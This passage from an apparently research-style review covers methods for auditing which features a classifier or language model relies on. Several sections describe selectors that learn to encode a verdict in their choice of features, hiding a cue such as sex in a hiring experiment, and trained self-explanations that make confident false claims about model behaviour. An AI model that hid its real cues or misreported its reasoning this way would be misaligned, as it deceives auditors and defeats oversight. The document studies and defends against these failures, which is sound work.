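So far, both kinds of error have cost the same. Now suppose that missing a "wolf" costs 300, while a false "wolf" still costs 100. If the buyer chooses in advance, the cheapest option is to buy all three features when each costs less than 9.5, only the collar when the price is between 9.5 and 21, and nothing above that. Snow alone is no longer the best purchase at any price, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Ruling out "wolf" because there is no snow is now an expensive risk, since one in five photographs without snow is a "wolf", compared with only three of the 33 with a collar.

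It makes a difference whether the penalty applies to a finished classifier or to one still in training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied the common practice of building unequal penalties into training. In their main example, a network learns to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and missing a case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. They compared two procedures. One trained the network with those weights. The other trained it without weights and adjusted its probabilities afterwards:

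adjusted probability = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

Here q is the network's estimate that the patient has pneumonia, in the case with only two diagnoses. Training without weights gave better results even on the weighted loss, which averaged 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the network trained with weights.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating learning to tell the cases apart from choosing an output for them. Heavy weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. The formula gives a best output of 92% if q is 10% and 99% if q is 50%. Because these outputs are so close, training with the weights does little to reward telling the two values of q apart.

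Final diagnoses improved less than the loss did, and on average they didn't improve for two of the four chest conditions tested. The study also didn't examine which features the networks used. It still gives a good reason to apply *L* only after training when the aim is to study an existing classifier, because training with a new penalty could produce a classifier that has learned something different.

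### Information boards and budgets

Psychologists have long hidden information to see what people look for. On an information board, each fact about each option is on a face-down card, and the experimenter records which cards a person turns over and in what order. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used such boards, and a computer version called Mouselab, to study how people choose. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) describes a later version in which participants plan a spider's route through a maze. Each location hides a gain or a loss, and participants pay a fee each time they click to reveal one. The fee stands in for the mental effort of considering a location, and the researchers treat each click as a sign that the participant considered it.

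Quiz bowl players face a similar trade-off, though there is no set charge for each clue. A moderator reads out a question that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and any player may interrupt with an answer. Waiting brings more clues, but an opponent may answer first. The timing of a buzz suggests that the clues so far were enough for that player, but it doesn't show which clue settled the answer, because everyone hears the clues in the same fixed order.

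Computer scientists came to the problem because measurements take money or time. In *Two Case Studies in Cost-Sensitive Concept Acquisition*, Tan and Schlimmer (1990) adapted two standard learning methods to account for the cost of measuring each feature, and tried them on a robot. Researchers now often call this active feature acquisition. The name can be confusing, because Saar-Tsechansky, Melville and Provost, in *Active Feature-Value Acquisition*, use almost the same term for acquiring missing values in the *training* data to improve a model.

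Contardo, Denoyer and Artières (2016), in *Sequential Cost-Sensitive Feature Acquisition*, train a system to minimise the average of

prediction loss + λ × (total price of the features acquired)

where λ sets how much prices matter compared with mistakes, and each feature can have its own price. Choosing a set in advance is the special case with a single round of buying. Their system learns two things together, a policy for choosing what to acquire next and a predictor that works with whatever the policy has acquired. On records of fetal heart monitoring, it reached about 70% accuracy with a fifth of the features, compared with 45% for an earlier cost-aware method. An ordinary decision tree, which also checks features one at a time, did better on a letter-recognition task.

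Such a system is useful for a hospital that wants cheaper diagnoses, but it doesn't reveal how an older classifier worked, because it trains a new predictor with a loss that depends on the true labels. An investigator could replace those labels with the older classifier's verdicts, as in the wolf example. The system would then find a cheap way to predict those verdicts, but the older classifier might reach them differently.

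### Inferring the cost of attention from choices

Economists study a harder version of the problem, in which nobody can see what the decision-maker looked at or what it cost to look. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) sets out a standard model in which an agent chooses what to learn before acting. The cost of learning may be effort or attention instead of money, but it is in the same units as the benefit, so it can be subtracted from the benefit.

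Andrew Caplin, one of the economists behind the X-ray study, and Mark Dean worked out how to test whether someone's choices fit such a model. One of their conditions concerns how attention varies with the stakes. Suppose a person does two tasks that differ only in the penalty for an error. She gets 10% of her verdicts wrong when the penalty is 50 and 15% wrong when it is 200. Her average penalties are 5 and 30, a total of 35. If she had swapped the care she took over the two tasks, they would have been 7.5 and 20, a total of 27.5. If a given level of care has the same cost in both tasks, the swap would leave her total cost of attention unchanged, so no such cost can explain her behaviour.

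This test can show whether a decision-maker responds sensibly to penalties, and it needs only the verdicts, the right answers and the penalties. It can't identify which features she used. The price scheme goes further by making her reveal features one by one, but a person may skip a feature that is worth its posted price because reading it is tedious.

### Do language models respond to prices?

A language model's purchases are informative only if it takes the price into account. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models on a game previously used with people. The player chooses between baskets that hold different numbers of several prizes. The player can see how many points each prize is worth, but has to spend points, usually 2, to see how many of that prize a basket holds.

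Some of the models revealed too much or too little. In one set of games, random choice would earn 150 points and perfect play about 184, while people averaged 161. GPT-4o Mini used so many points revealing cells that it earned only 143, less than random choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without revealing anything and earned 147. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as people, at 163. An investigator would learn little about what a model relies on if it reveals nearly everything or nearly nothing. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well be better at deciding how much to reveal.

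*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested more directly whether a model adapts to a stated penalty. Qwen3-8B was given factual questions and could look up information before answering. A lookup multiplied its reward for a correct answer by a number between 0.1 and 0.65, which varied from question to question. With reasoning switched off, the model looked something up for 97.7% of the questions, almost regardless of the penalty. With reasoning on, it did so for 61.4%, but still adapted only weakly. Unlike a fixed deduction, this penalty applies only when the answer is correct.

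The model had more trouble with the probabilities than with the arithmetic. In a simpler game, one of three boxes held a prize, and the model could check boxes at a cost before choosing one. It followed the researchers' optimal policy in 23% of games when the prompt didn't give each box's chance of holding the prize, and in 94% when it did. With reasoning switched off, the same information raised the figure only from 11% to 20%.

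This is a problem because the scheme was supposed to work without self-knowledge. To decide whether the snow is worth 5, a model needs to estimate how likely the snow is to change its verdict. If that estimate is poor, the model's purchases can be as unreliable as its explanations. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen's stated confidence in its answers was badly inaccurate until they corrected it using data on how often those answers had been right.

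Training on rewards doesn't guarantee sensible choices about what to check either. In a programming task, Ding and colleagues' model could check details of a file's format or run its code straight away, and each action discounted its reward. After training on the discounted rewards alone, the model always checked something first, even when running the code carried a relatively small discount. When training also supplied estimated probabilities, the model adapted its choices to the size of the discounts.

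Limiting how many features a model can see can partly replace charging a price for them. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let models open up to two, three or four of seven free cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The models nearly always opened as many as they could, so only their choice of cards was informative. With a limit of three or four, every model opened the card on the worst case in at least 90% of runs. The 198 students who did a similar task opened at most one card in 41% of their decisions, although the cards were free for them too. Reading was apparently a burden for the students but not for the models.

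### Why a purchase does not prove reliance

Even a model that responds perfectly to prices might buy features it doesn't normally rely on, or skip some that it does.

Hiding the features changes the task. A classifier that normally receives complete photographs has no rule for "snow unknown", so someone has to fill the gap with a blank patch, an average value or a new model. A language model can read "snow: hidden", but it may treat this as "no snow" or give the muzzle more weight than it would with the whole description.

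The decision-maker also has to choose from a list of names before seeing any values, which invites the kind of theorising that makes self-reports unreliable. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment tended to choose the rightmost stockings, but they would probably not have paid to learn where each pair lay on the table. A model that relies on snow might pay to see the muzzle because muzzles are a sensible way to recognise wolves. Feedback over many rounds could teach it to buy snow instead, but its choices might then reflect what it learned during the test rather than what it relied on before.

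Models see some cues without having to request them. Chandramouli and Gernand described the same outcomes as either gains or losses, and this wording was always visible. With no cards, all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the outcomes were described as losses. GPT-4o-mini still showed a gap of 66 points when it could open four cards. A list of the cards it opened would include the worst case but omit the wording, even though the wording had a large effect on its choice. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a similar result in people, who searched for the same information under both wordings even where the wording changed their choices.

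A feature with a low charge can also displace the usual cue. For the classifier that ignores snow, suppose the charge is 20 each for the muzzle and the collar but 15 for snow. The average total, including penalties for errors, is then 31 for the collar alone and 29 for snow alone. The best choice is therefore snow, which this classifier never uses, because it happens to predict the classifier's verdicts fairly well.

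In their game, Cherep and colleagues cut the price of revealing one randomly chosen prize from 3 points to 1. The chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would look at that prize first rose from 66% to 93%, and for people it rose from 58% to 81%. Starting with cheaper information is often reasonable, but the order of purchases then reflects the prices as well as the importance of the prizes. Equal prices reduce this problem but don't remove it, because one feature may still be a good stand-in for two others that together cost twice as much.

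In medical diagnosis, purchases can change a lot while the underlying model stays the same. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult published cases into a game in which a doctor or a model asks questions, orders tests and then names the disease. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and spent an average of $7,850 per case. Its instructions didn't mention prices, so it had no stated reason to economise.

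The researchers then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom objected to expensive tests. In one configuration, the panel reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400. In a case of poisoning by hand sanitiser, the plain model ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitiser, which made the scan unnecessary, and then confirmed the answer with a targeted test. Because o3 ordered different tests in the two setups, neither bill is a record of what it relies on regardless of setup. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) likewise wraps a model in a search procedure that weighs the expected information from each action against its cost, so the purchases depend on the procedure as well as on the model.

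Both medical studies aim at correct diagnoses, and scoring against the truth measures how *useful* a feature is. Suppose the animals in the 100 photographs are wolves exactly when they have a long muzzle and no collar. If all features have the same price, whatever it is, a well-informed buyer who is charged for mistakes about the animals will never buy snow. The buyer's choices would then miss the classifier's reliance on snow, which is the fault an auditor would most want to find.

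### Testing the purchases

These problems suggest using the scheme to find candidate cues and then checking them by intervention. When a model buys "snow", the experimenter can answer "snow" in one conversation and "no snow" in another, keeping everything else the same. If the verdict never changes, the model paid for something it didn't use. If it does change, the model relies on snow at least when other features are hidden, and the experimenter can repeat the edit on complete descriptions to check whether it also does so when nothing is hidden. Features that the model didn't buy need the same check, since it may have passed them over because of the price, a cheap substitute or a mistaken theory.

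No known experiment tests the whole scheme on a current language model, and neither Armstrong nor anyone else is known to have proposed identifying decisive features this way. Existing studies test parts of it, such as whether models respond to costs or buy useful information, but none compares a model's purchases with the cues it has been shown to rely on.

Researchers could make that comparison by planting a cue. They could train one model to rely on snow and another to ignore it, confirm the difference by editing complete descriptions, and then offer both models the same features at a range of prices. The scheme would pass if the snow-using model paid for snow and the other didn't, and if this held when the researchers changed the prices of the other features. The meaning of the purchases would also depend on who makes them. An outside program that knows all the verdicts can calculate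 the cheapest purchases, as in the wolf example, but these measure how well features predict the model's verdicts. When the model buys for itself, its purchases show which features it predicts it will need. If the buyer has already seen the whole input, its choice of which features to reveal can encode the verdict.

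## How a selector can hide the cue, and how to check it

Researchers who built classifiers from two networks found that the choice of features can encode the verdict. One network (the selector) picks a few features, and the other (the predictor) gives the verdict from those alone. This design is attractive because the selected features seem bound to be the reason for the verdict.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early system of this kind for beer reviews. The selector picked words from a review, and the predictor used them to estimate the reviewer's star ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. The researchers trained both networks together to minimise

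cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours whole phrases over scattered words. The system learned without labels showing which words were good reasons. For appearance, it selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a method based on attention, the weights a network assigns to each word.

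This result shows that the selections were plausible, because it compares them with people's markings. It doesn't show how the predictor used the words.

### Passing the verdict through the choice of features

Suppose a selector and a predictor learn together to reproduce the snow-using classifier's verdicts on the 100 photographs of wolves and huskies. The selector receives the whole photograph but may reveal only one feature to the predictor. The two networks can develop a code in which the selector reveals whether there is a collar if the verdict is "wolf", and reveals the muzzle if it is "husky". The predictor then gets all 100 verdicts right by responding only to which feature it receives, regardless of what that feature looks like. For an animal in snow with a short muzzle and a collar, the system displays the collar and outputs "wolf".

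Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training favours such codes. The best joint solution never selects more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature. They also found a code in L2X, a popular method that trains the two networks together. L2X identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, because the selector had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected.

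Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. The selector could reveal nothing when there is snow, and the muzzle and collar when there isn't. The predictor would answer "wolf" whenever it received nothing, and otherwise check for a long muzzle and no collar. It would again get every verdict right, but the snow would never appear in an explanation. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk of dying when their troponin level is abnormal, which is a sign of heart injury, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when the level is normal. A jointly trained selector could show the scan or the X-ray and leave out the troponin.

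*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) concludes that the selected features can't count as an explanation if nobody understands how the selector chose them. A powerful selector can work out the verdict by any method and then pass it on through its choice of features.

### Checking selections with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor that never had a chance to learn the code:

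1. Hide each feature of each training input with a probability of one half, whatever the input contains.
2. Train a new predictor on these randomly masked inputs.
3. Give it the features that the selector picked, and measure its accuracy.

The new predictor is trained on randomly chosen features, so the choice of features carries no information about the label. The predictor can learn only from the features themselves. Retraining a predictor on the selector's own choices would not work, because it could also learn how those choices encode the label.

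In the wolf example, an independent predictor should predict "wolf" from "no collar" and "husky" from a short muzzle. It gets 82 of the 100 verdicts right from the coded selections. The jointly trained predictor got all 100 right, and the independent one would get 90 if the selector always revealed the snow.

On the handwritten digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, that learns alongside a predictor trained on random selections. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On artificial data with a feature that determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best.

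However, a selector can also learn to exploit the independent predictor. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to deliberately encode a label in a selection. One picks words statistically associated with the label, and the other picks words that push the independent predictor towards that label. Both could score above the cutoff meant to expose encoding, even though they used nothing from the original model except its predicted labels.

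The same trick would work on the wolf photographs. A selector can hide the snow by revealing a long muzzle or a missing collar for nearly every "wolf", and a short muzzle or a collar for every "husky". The independent predictor then gets all 100 verdicts right, and the selector has to reveal the snow only once, for the snowy photograph with a short muzzle and a collar. The trick works because a long muzzle usually goes with "wolf", and the test doesn't check what the same evidence would show about a husky.

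### Adding an adversary

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, make that question part of the system. In their example of a code, sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. The selector shows only sea for boats and only sky for islands, so the predictor learns to treat sea as proof of a boat and sky as proof of an island. An adversary can then make the predictor answer "island" by showing it only the sky from a picture of a boat.

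The system has three parts, named after characters from the legend of King Arthur:

1. **Merlin**, the helpful selector, picks features that should lead to the correct class.
2. **Morgana**, the adversarial selector, picks features from the same input that should lead to the wrong class.
3. **Arthur**, the verifier, receives features without knowing who sent them. He names a class or answers "Don't know!".

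Arthur's training penalises him for missing the correct class when Merlin sends the features, and for naming the wrong class when Morgana does. If he accepts sea as proof of a boat, Morgana can mislead him with the sea from pictures of islands, so he learns to abstain when he sees only sea. Sending sea then no longer helps Merlin, who has to find features that Morgana can't use to mislead Arthur, such as the boat itself.

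Two numbers measure the result. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues calculate each number separately for the two classes and use the lower value, so good performance on one class can't hide failure on the other.

On the wolf photographs, Morgana defeats the selector that hid the snow. She can show Arthur a long muzzle or a missing collar from 25 of the 40 "husky" photographs, and if he accepts these as proof of "wolf", he will be wrong each time. Suppose Arthur instead accepts only snow as proof of "wolf", and either a collar or a short muzzle as proof of "husky". Merlin can prove every "husky" but only the 50 "wolf" photographs with snow, so completeness is 50/60, or 83%. Morgana can mislead Arthur on the four snowy photographs with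 a collar or a short muzzle, so soundness is 56/60, or 93%.

### From two measurements to a guarantee

The guarantee is about average precision. To calculate it, take an input and the features Merlin selected from it. Among all inputs with those features, find the share that belong to the same class, then average this share over the inputs. A value of 1 means that Merlin's features always settle the class, while 0.5 means that, with two equally common classes, they carry no information. If completeness is at least 1 − ε_c and soundness at least 1 − ε_s, then

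average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) × ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α) × ε_s / B]

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The other two quantities, κ and α, describe ways uninformative features could go undetected.

The first, κ, measures what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. In their example, one class contains six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of six fish. The other contains six pictures of a single fish each and one picture of six fruits. Every individual fruit and fish appears once in each class, so none of them carries information about the class. But Merlin and Arthur can agree that a fruit means the first class and a fish means the second, and this fails on only two of the 14 pictures, the ones with six items. Here κ is 6, which is large enough to keep the formula's lower bound on average precision, 0.36, below the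 true value of 0.5.

The second quantity, α, compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. When an input of the wrong class contains a feature that Merlin uses, she should use it successfully about as often as he does, though she doesn't have to play perfectly. If α is small, high soundness may only mean that Morgana searched badly.

For the wolf photographs, ε_c is 1/6, ε_s is 1/15 and B is 1.5. A perfect Morgana gives α = 1, and κ is at most 3, the number of features available to select in each input. The formula guarantees an average precision of at least 0.63. The actual precision is about 0.95 if Merlin reveals the muzzle for the ten "wolf" photographs he can't prove.

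κ is usually impossible to calculate for a realistic dataset. The limit based on the number of features helps little for images, because the number of possible sets of pixels grows exponentially. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that a network would struggle to find and exploit an arrangement like the fruit and fish, but they leave the question open. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound was always below the measured precision. It was close to the precision when Merlin could show many pixels and further below it when he could show few. The theorem also assumes two classes, with one correct class for each input.

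Merlin can get a perfect score without revealing every cue. If he may show two features, he can prove every verdict on the wolf photographs, and Morgana can't disprove any. But he can do this by showing a long muzzle and no collar whenever both features are present, so that he shows snow in only four of the 50 photographs that have it. Those explanations would be true but would mislead someone who wanted to know how the original classifier handles snow. To learn that, an auditor needs to ask for the other sufficient sets as well.

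*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies a similar structure to large language models. One model defends an answer over several rounds while another challenges it, and neither is trained further. The paper claims no formal guarantee, because a verifier near the limit of its knowledge may reject a good argument or accept a flawed one. It reports strong results on difficult chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging. These results concern an answer's reliability and don't show which cues produced it.

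### A selector with a reason to hide something

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether their system could expose a selector that had an incentive to hide a feature. They used US census records and trained the system to accept men and reject women, as a discriminating employer might. Merlin could show one feature of each person and was penalized for showing "sex". The researchers had removed marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) because both are strongly correlated with sex. The completeness and soundness figures below come from their poster on the same work.

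| Soundness required? | Penalty for showing "sex" | What Merlin showed | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Sex | 100% | not reported |
| No | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | 100% | not reported |
| Yes | 3.5 | Sex | 100% | 90.6% |
| Yes | 10 | Other features | 45% | 90.1% |

When Merlin was penalized for showing sex and soundness was not required, Merlin used the same kind of code as in the wolf example. A reader of the explanations would have concluded that the system classified people by education and working hours, when it was sorting them perfectly by sex. Morgana could exploit the code by showing a woman's education or a man's working hours. Once the researchers required soundness, Merlin had to either show sex and accept the penalty or hide it and lose the ability to discriminate.

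Ordinary explanation methods did not force this choice. For each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, the researchers trained conventional networks on the same task and penalised them when the method highlighted sex. Every network stayed above 98% accuracy, and no explanation highlighted sex strongly.

When the researchers put marital status and relationship back, Merlin could hide sex and still reach 71% completeness with soundness required, mostly by showing relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. The adversary stops Merlin from using its choice of features as a code, but it can't remove correlations in the data. Someone still has to notice that relationship may be a stand-in for sex and decide whether an employer may use it.

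Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial hiring systems, with auditors running their own Morgana. The auditor's Morgana would need to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin. Otherwise, the system could pass because the auditor's search was too weak. A company would also have to replace its existing classifier, because the guarantee applies only to a system that classifies using the selected features.

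### When people choose what the classifier sees

People who want a particular verdict can act as selectors too. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of American college applicants who take two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college can't tell them from applicants who took only one test.

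Suppose a college wants to accept people who took only the ACT and did well, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because anyone with a low SAT score would leave it out. In the researchers' example, the classifier with the fewest errors therefore rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score. An auditor who edited applications would find that deleting a high SAT score hurts an applicant with a high ACT score. The classifier does rely on whether the SAT score is missing, but it does so because other applicants might be hiding a low one.

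Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding a feature can never improve a person's verdict. They prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of smaller ones, each with its own set of required features. Each smaller classifier rejects anyone who leaves out a feature it requires, and the collection accepts a person if any of the smaller classifiers does. They also modify logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted features, by making every feature and weight zero or positive, so that leaving a feature out can never raise the total.

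They tested these methods on credit applications from four countries, after deleting 20% of the values at random to imitate values missing for innocent reasons. The table gives the accuracy on two of the datasets with four features.

| Method | Australia, honest | Australia, strategic | Germany, honest | Germany, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful collection of classifiers | 79.2% | 79.2% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
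| Separate model for each set of reported features | 80.8% | 54.5% | 63.1% | 50.8% |

On the Australian data, the ordinary method was slightly better when everyone was honest, but only a little better than guessing when applicants withheld whatever hurt them. The researchers simulated applicants who all knew the classifier and responded perfectly, so real losses might be smaller. Another ordinary method, which filled gaps with average values, lost only half a percentage point on the same data, because the average values of those features happened to count against the applicant.

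A husky's owner has the same incentive to crop out the snow. A truthful classifier would label a photograph "husky" only if it showed bare ground and either a short muzzle or a collar, so the owner would gain nothing by cropping. An auditor who tested the original classifier only on uncropped photographs would overestimate how often snow affected its labels in practice.

### Paying for an accurate report

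A report in words gives its author more room than a choice of features, and nobody can check directly whether it describes the true cause of a verdict. An investigator can still reward the author according to how well the report predicts what the classifier does next:

1. The author writes a report on how the classifier reaches its verdicts.
2. After the report is final, the investigator draws new inputs, including edited copies of existing ones.
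3. A predictor reads the report and gives a probability of "wolf" for each new input.
4. The investigator runs the classifier on those inputs and scores the probabilities.
5. The author's reward is the improvement over a predictor who did the same task without the report.

The author must not see the new inputs until the report is finished. Otherwise, the author could list the classifier's verdicts on those inputs and get full marks without explaining anything. The report also needs a length limit, because a long enough report could list the verdict for every possible input to a small classifier.

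The score should make it best for the predictor to state the probability they actually believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The best-known example is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If *p* is the stated probability of "wolf", and *y* is 1 when the verdict is "wolf" and 0 when it is "husky", the penalty is

Brier penalty = (p − y)²

If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

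q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the honest answer, *q*, gives the lowest average penalty. For example, the snow-using classifier labels 20% of the photographs without snow "wolf". Someone who states 20% for such a photograph has an average penalty of 0.16, someone who states 0% has 0.20, and someone who states 50% has 0.25. A penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *y* would not be proper, because it would average 0.32 for the honest answer of 20% and only 0.20 for 0%.

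The reward in the fifth step keeps this property, because the author can't affect the penalty of the predictor who works without the report. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison to isolate the effect of an explanation. Mayne and colleagues also made this comparison in their prediction test.

### Predictive reports that name the wrong feature

The scheme rewards prediction, so a report can earn money by naming a feature that the classifier doesn't use. The table gives the average Brier penalty for several reports on the two wolf classifiers. The investigator either draws the new inputs from the 100 photographs or edits them so that all eight combinations of features are equally common. The predictor knows which method the investigator uses and gives the best probability that the named features allow.

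| Classifier | Report | Drawn from the photographs | All combinations equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-using | None | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| Snow-using | "It depends on snow" | 0.080 | 0.094 |
| Snow-using | "It depends on a long muzzle with no collar" | 0.036 | 0.188 |
| Snow-using | The full rule | 0 | 0 |
| Snow-ignoring | None | 0.246 | 0.188 |
| Snow-ignoring | "It depends on snow" | 0.117 | 0.188 |
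| Snow-ignoring | "It depends on a long muzzle with no collar" | 0 | 0 |

On the photographs, falsely reporting that the snow-ignoring classifier depends on snow removes more than half of the penalty, but it removes none of it once the edits separate snow from the other features. For the snow-using classifier, the partial report that leaves out snow scores higher than the one that mentions it on the photographs, but lower with the edits.

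The author always gets the highest reward for stating the full rule. This is an advantage over rewarding a model for mentioning a factor that changed its verdict, because that reward discourages the model from naming a feature that is sufficient but not necessary. Here the author gets a higher reward for reporting that snow is enough, because some of the new inputs show snow on an animal with a short muzzle or a collar.

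However, the investigator has to vary the right features. If nobody separates snow from the muzzle and collar, the scheme has the same weakness as an ordinary test set. Editing only the features that the report names is risky, because an author could avoid scrutiny of the snow by not mentioning it. The investigator therefore needs a separate list of candidate features.

The author and the predictor could also develop a code, as a jointly trained selector and predictor can. If they trained together, the predictor might learn to read a phrase about muzzles as "snow", and a human reader would not notice. Using a predictor that has never trained with the author makes this harder, and people can make some of the same predictions as a check. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions with and without explanations for both human users and language models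 acting as judges.

A model that reports on itself can also earn the reward by changing its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores a language model's explanation by how well an outside predictor can use it to anticipate the model's behaviour. Its example is a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it is useful to an overseer. A model rewarded only for being predictable might move towards such a policy. An investigator studying an existing classifier should therefore freeze it and train only the model that writes the report.

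### Results with large models

Experiments on current language models have not yet shown that training produces reports worth obtaining. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether explanations of a model's unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts help five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict what that model will do when the prompt changes. Before training, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help the predictors more than reading the transcript alone. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse.

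The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Believing them may have done little harm to a weak predictor's accuracy, but a strong predictor abandoned better guesses of its own. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, and an investigator who used only weak predictors would have ended up with reports that misled strong ones.

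These results are worse than those of Mayne and colleagues, whose questions came mostly from structured records. Those records already listed the relevant features, so the model had only a few to choose from in each explanation. An open-ended prompt has no such list, so the model has to find the cue as well as describe its effect.

The Brier penalty would at least penalize confident errors heavily. A predictor who trusts a wrong report and states 95% receives a penalty of 0.90 if the verdict goes the other way, compared with 0.36 for one who states 60%. That gives the author a reason to admit uncertainty, but it can't supply knowledge the author lacks.

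## Looking inside the model for the features it uses

Editing inputs, penalizing the use of features and rewarding predictive reports all depend on comparing verdicts, so none of them can separate two classifiers that give the same verdict on every input the investigator has. For example, the snow-using and snow-ignoring classifiers disagree on four of the 100 photographs of wolves and huskies. On the other 96, both label the same 56 "wolf" and the same 40 "husky", so comparing verdicts on those 96 cannot separate them.

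Researchers call two classifiers behaviourally identical on a set of inputs A if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in A

where f(x) and g(x) are their verdicts on the input x.

New inputs help if the classifiers disagree somewhere outside A and the investigator can find or make an input where they disagree. One photograph of a short-muzzled husky in snow would separate the two wolf classifiers. The investigator can see the disagreement without a label, but needs either a label or a view about which feature should count to decide which classifier is right. No query can separate two classifiers that agree on every possible input. For example, the network that combines the muzzle and the collar into a "looks wild" signal differs from the original snow-using classifier only in how it computes the verdict, though that may still matter if someone retrains it later.

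In cases between these extremes, a separating input exists but the investigator can't use it, perhaps because nobody has thought of varying the snow or because nobody can supply the labels. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that, for advanced language models trained on human feedback, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the training rewards equally well. Separating those two rules would take examples of bad behaviour that overseers approve of, but overseers fail to recognise those examples.

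An investigator with access to the model's internals can also change the signals inside it. Suppose they know where the snow-using classifier stores the information that there is snow, and they switch that signal on while the classifier processes a husky on grass. The verdict changes to "wolf", as it does for all 40 huskies. If the snow-ignoring classifier stores such a signal, switching it on changes nothing. With this test, the 96 photographs are enough to tell the classifiers apart. Switching the signal off would not have worked, because all 46 snowy photographs also show a long muzzle and no collar, so their verdicts would stay the same.

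All of this assumes that somebody has found the snow signal and knows that it stands for snow.

### Information that is present but unused

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. To find out what information they contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations alone. If a probe can predict whether the input shows snow, the activations carry information about snow. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that such studies peaked in 2016–2019. They warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network implies.

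It doesn't follow that the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They removed a property from the activations and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words:

1. Train a probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe used, where a direction is a weighted combination of the activations.
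3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest value.
4. Let the model predict the word from the reduced activations, and compare its accuracy with what it was before.
5. As a control, delete the same number of random directions instead, since any damage might lower accuracy.

The table gives the results for words that BERT could see in the sentence, which is why its accuracy starts so high.

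| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest value) | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
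| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
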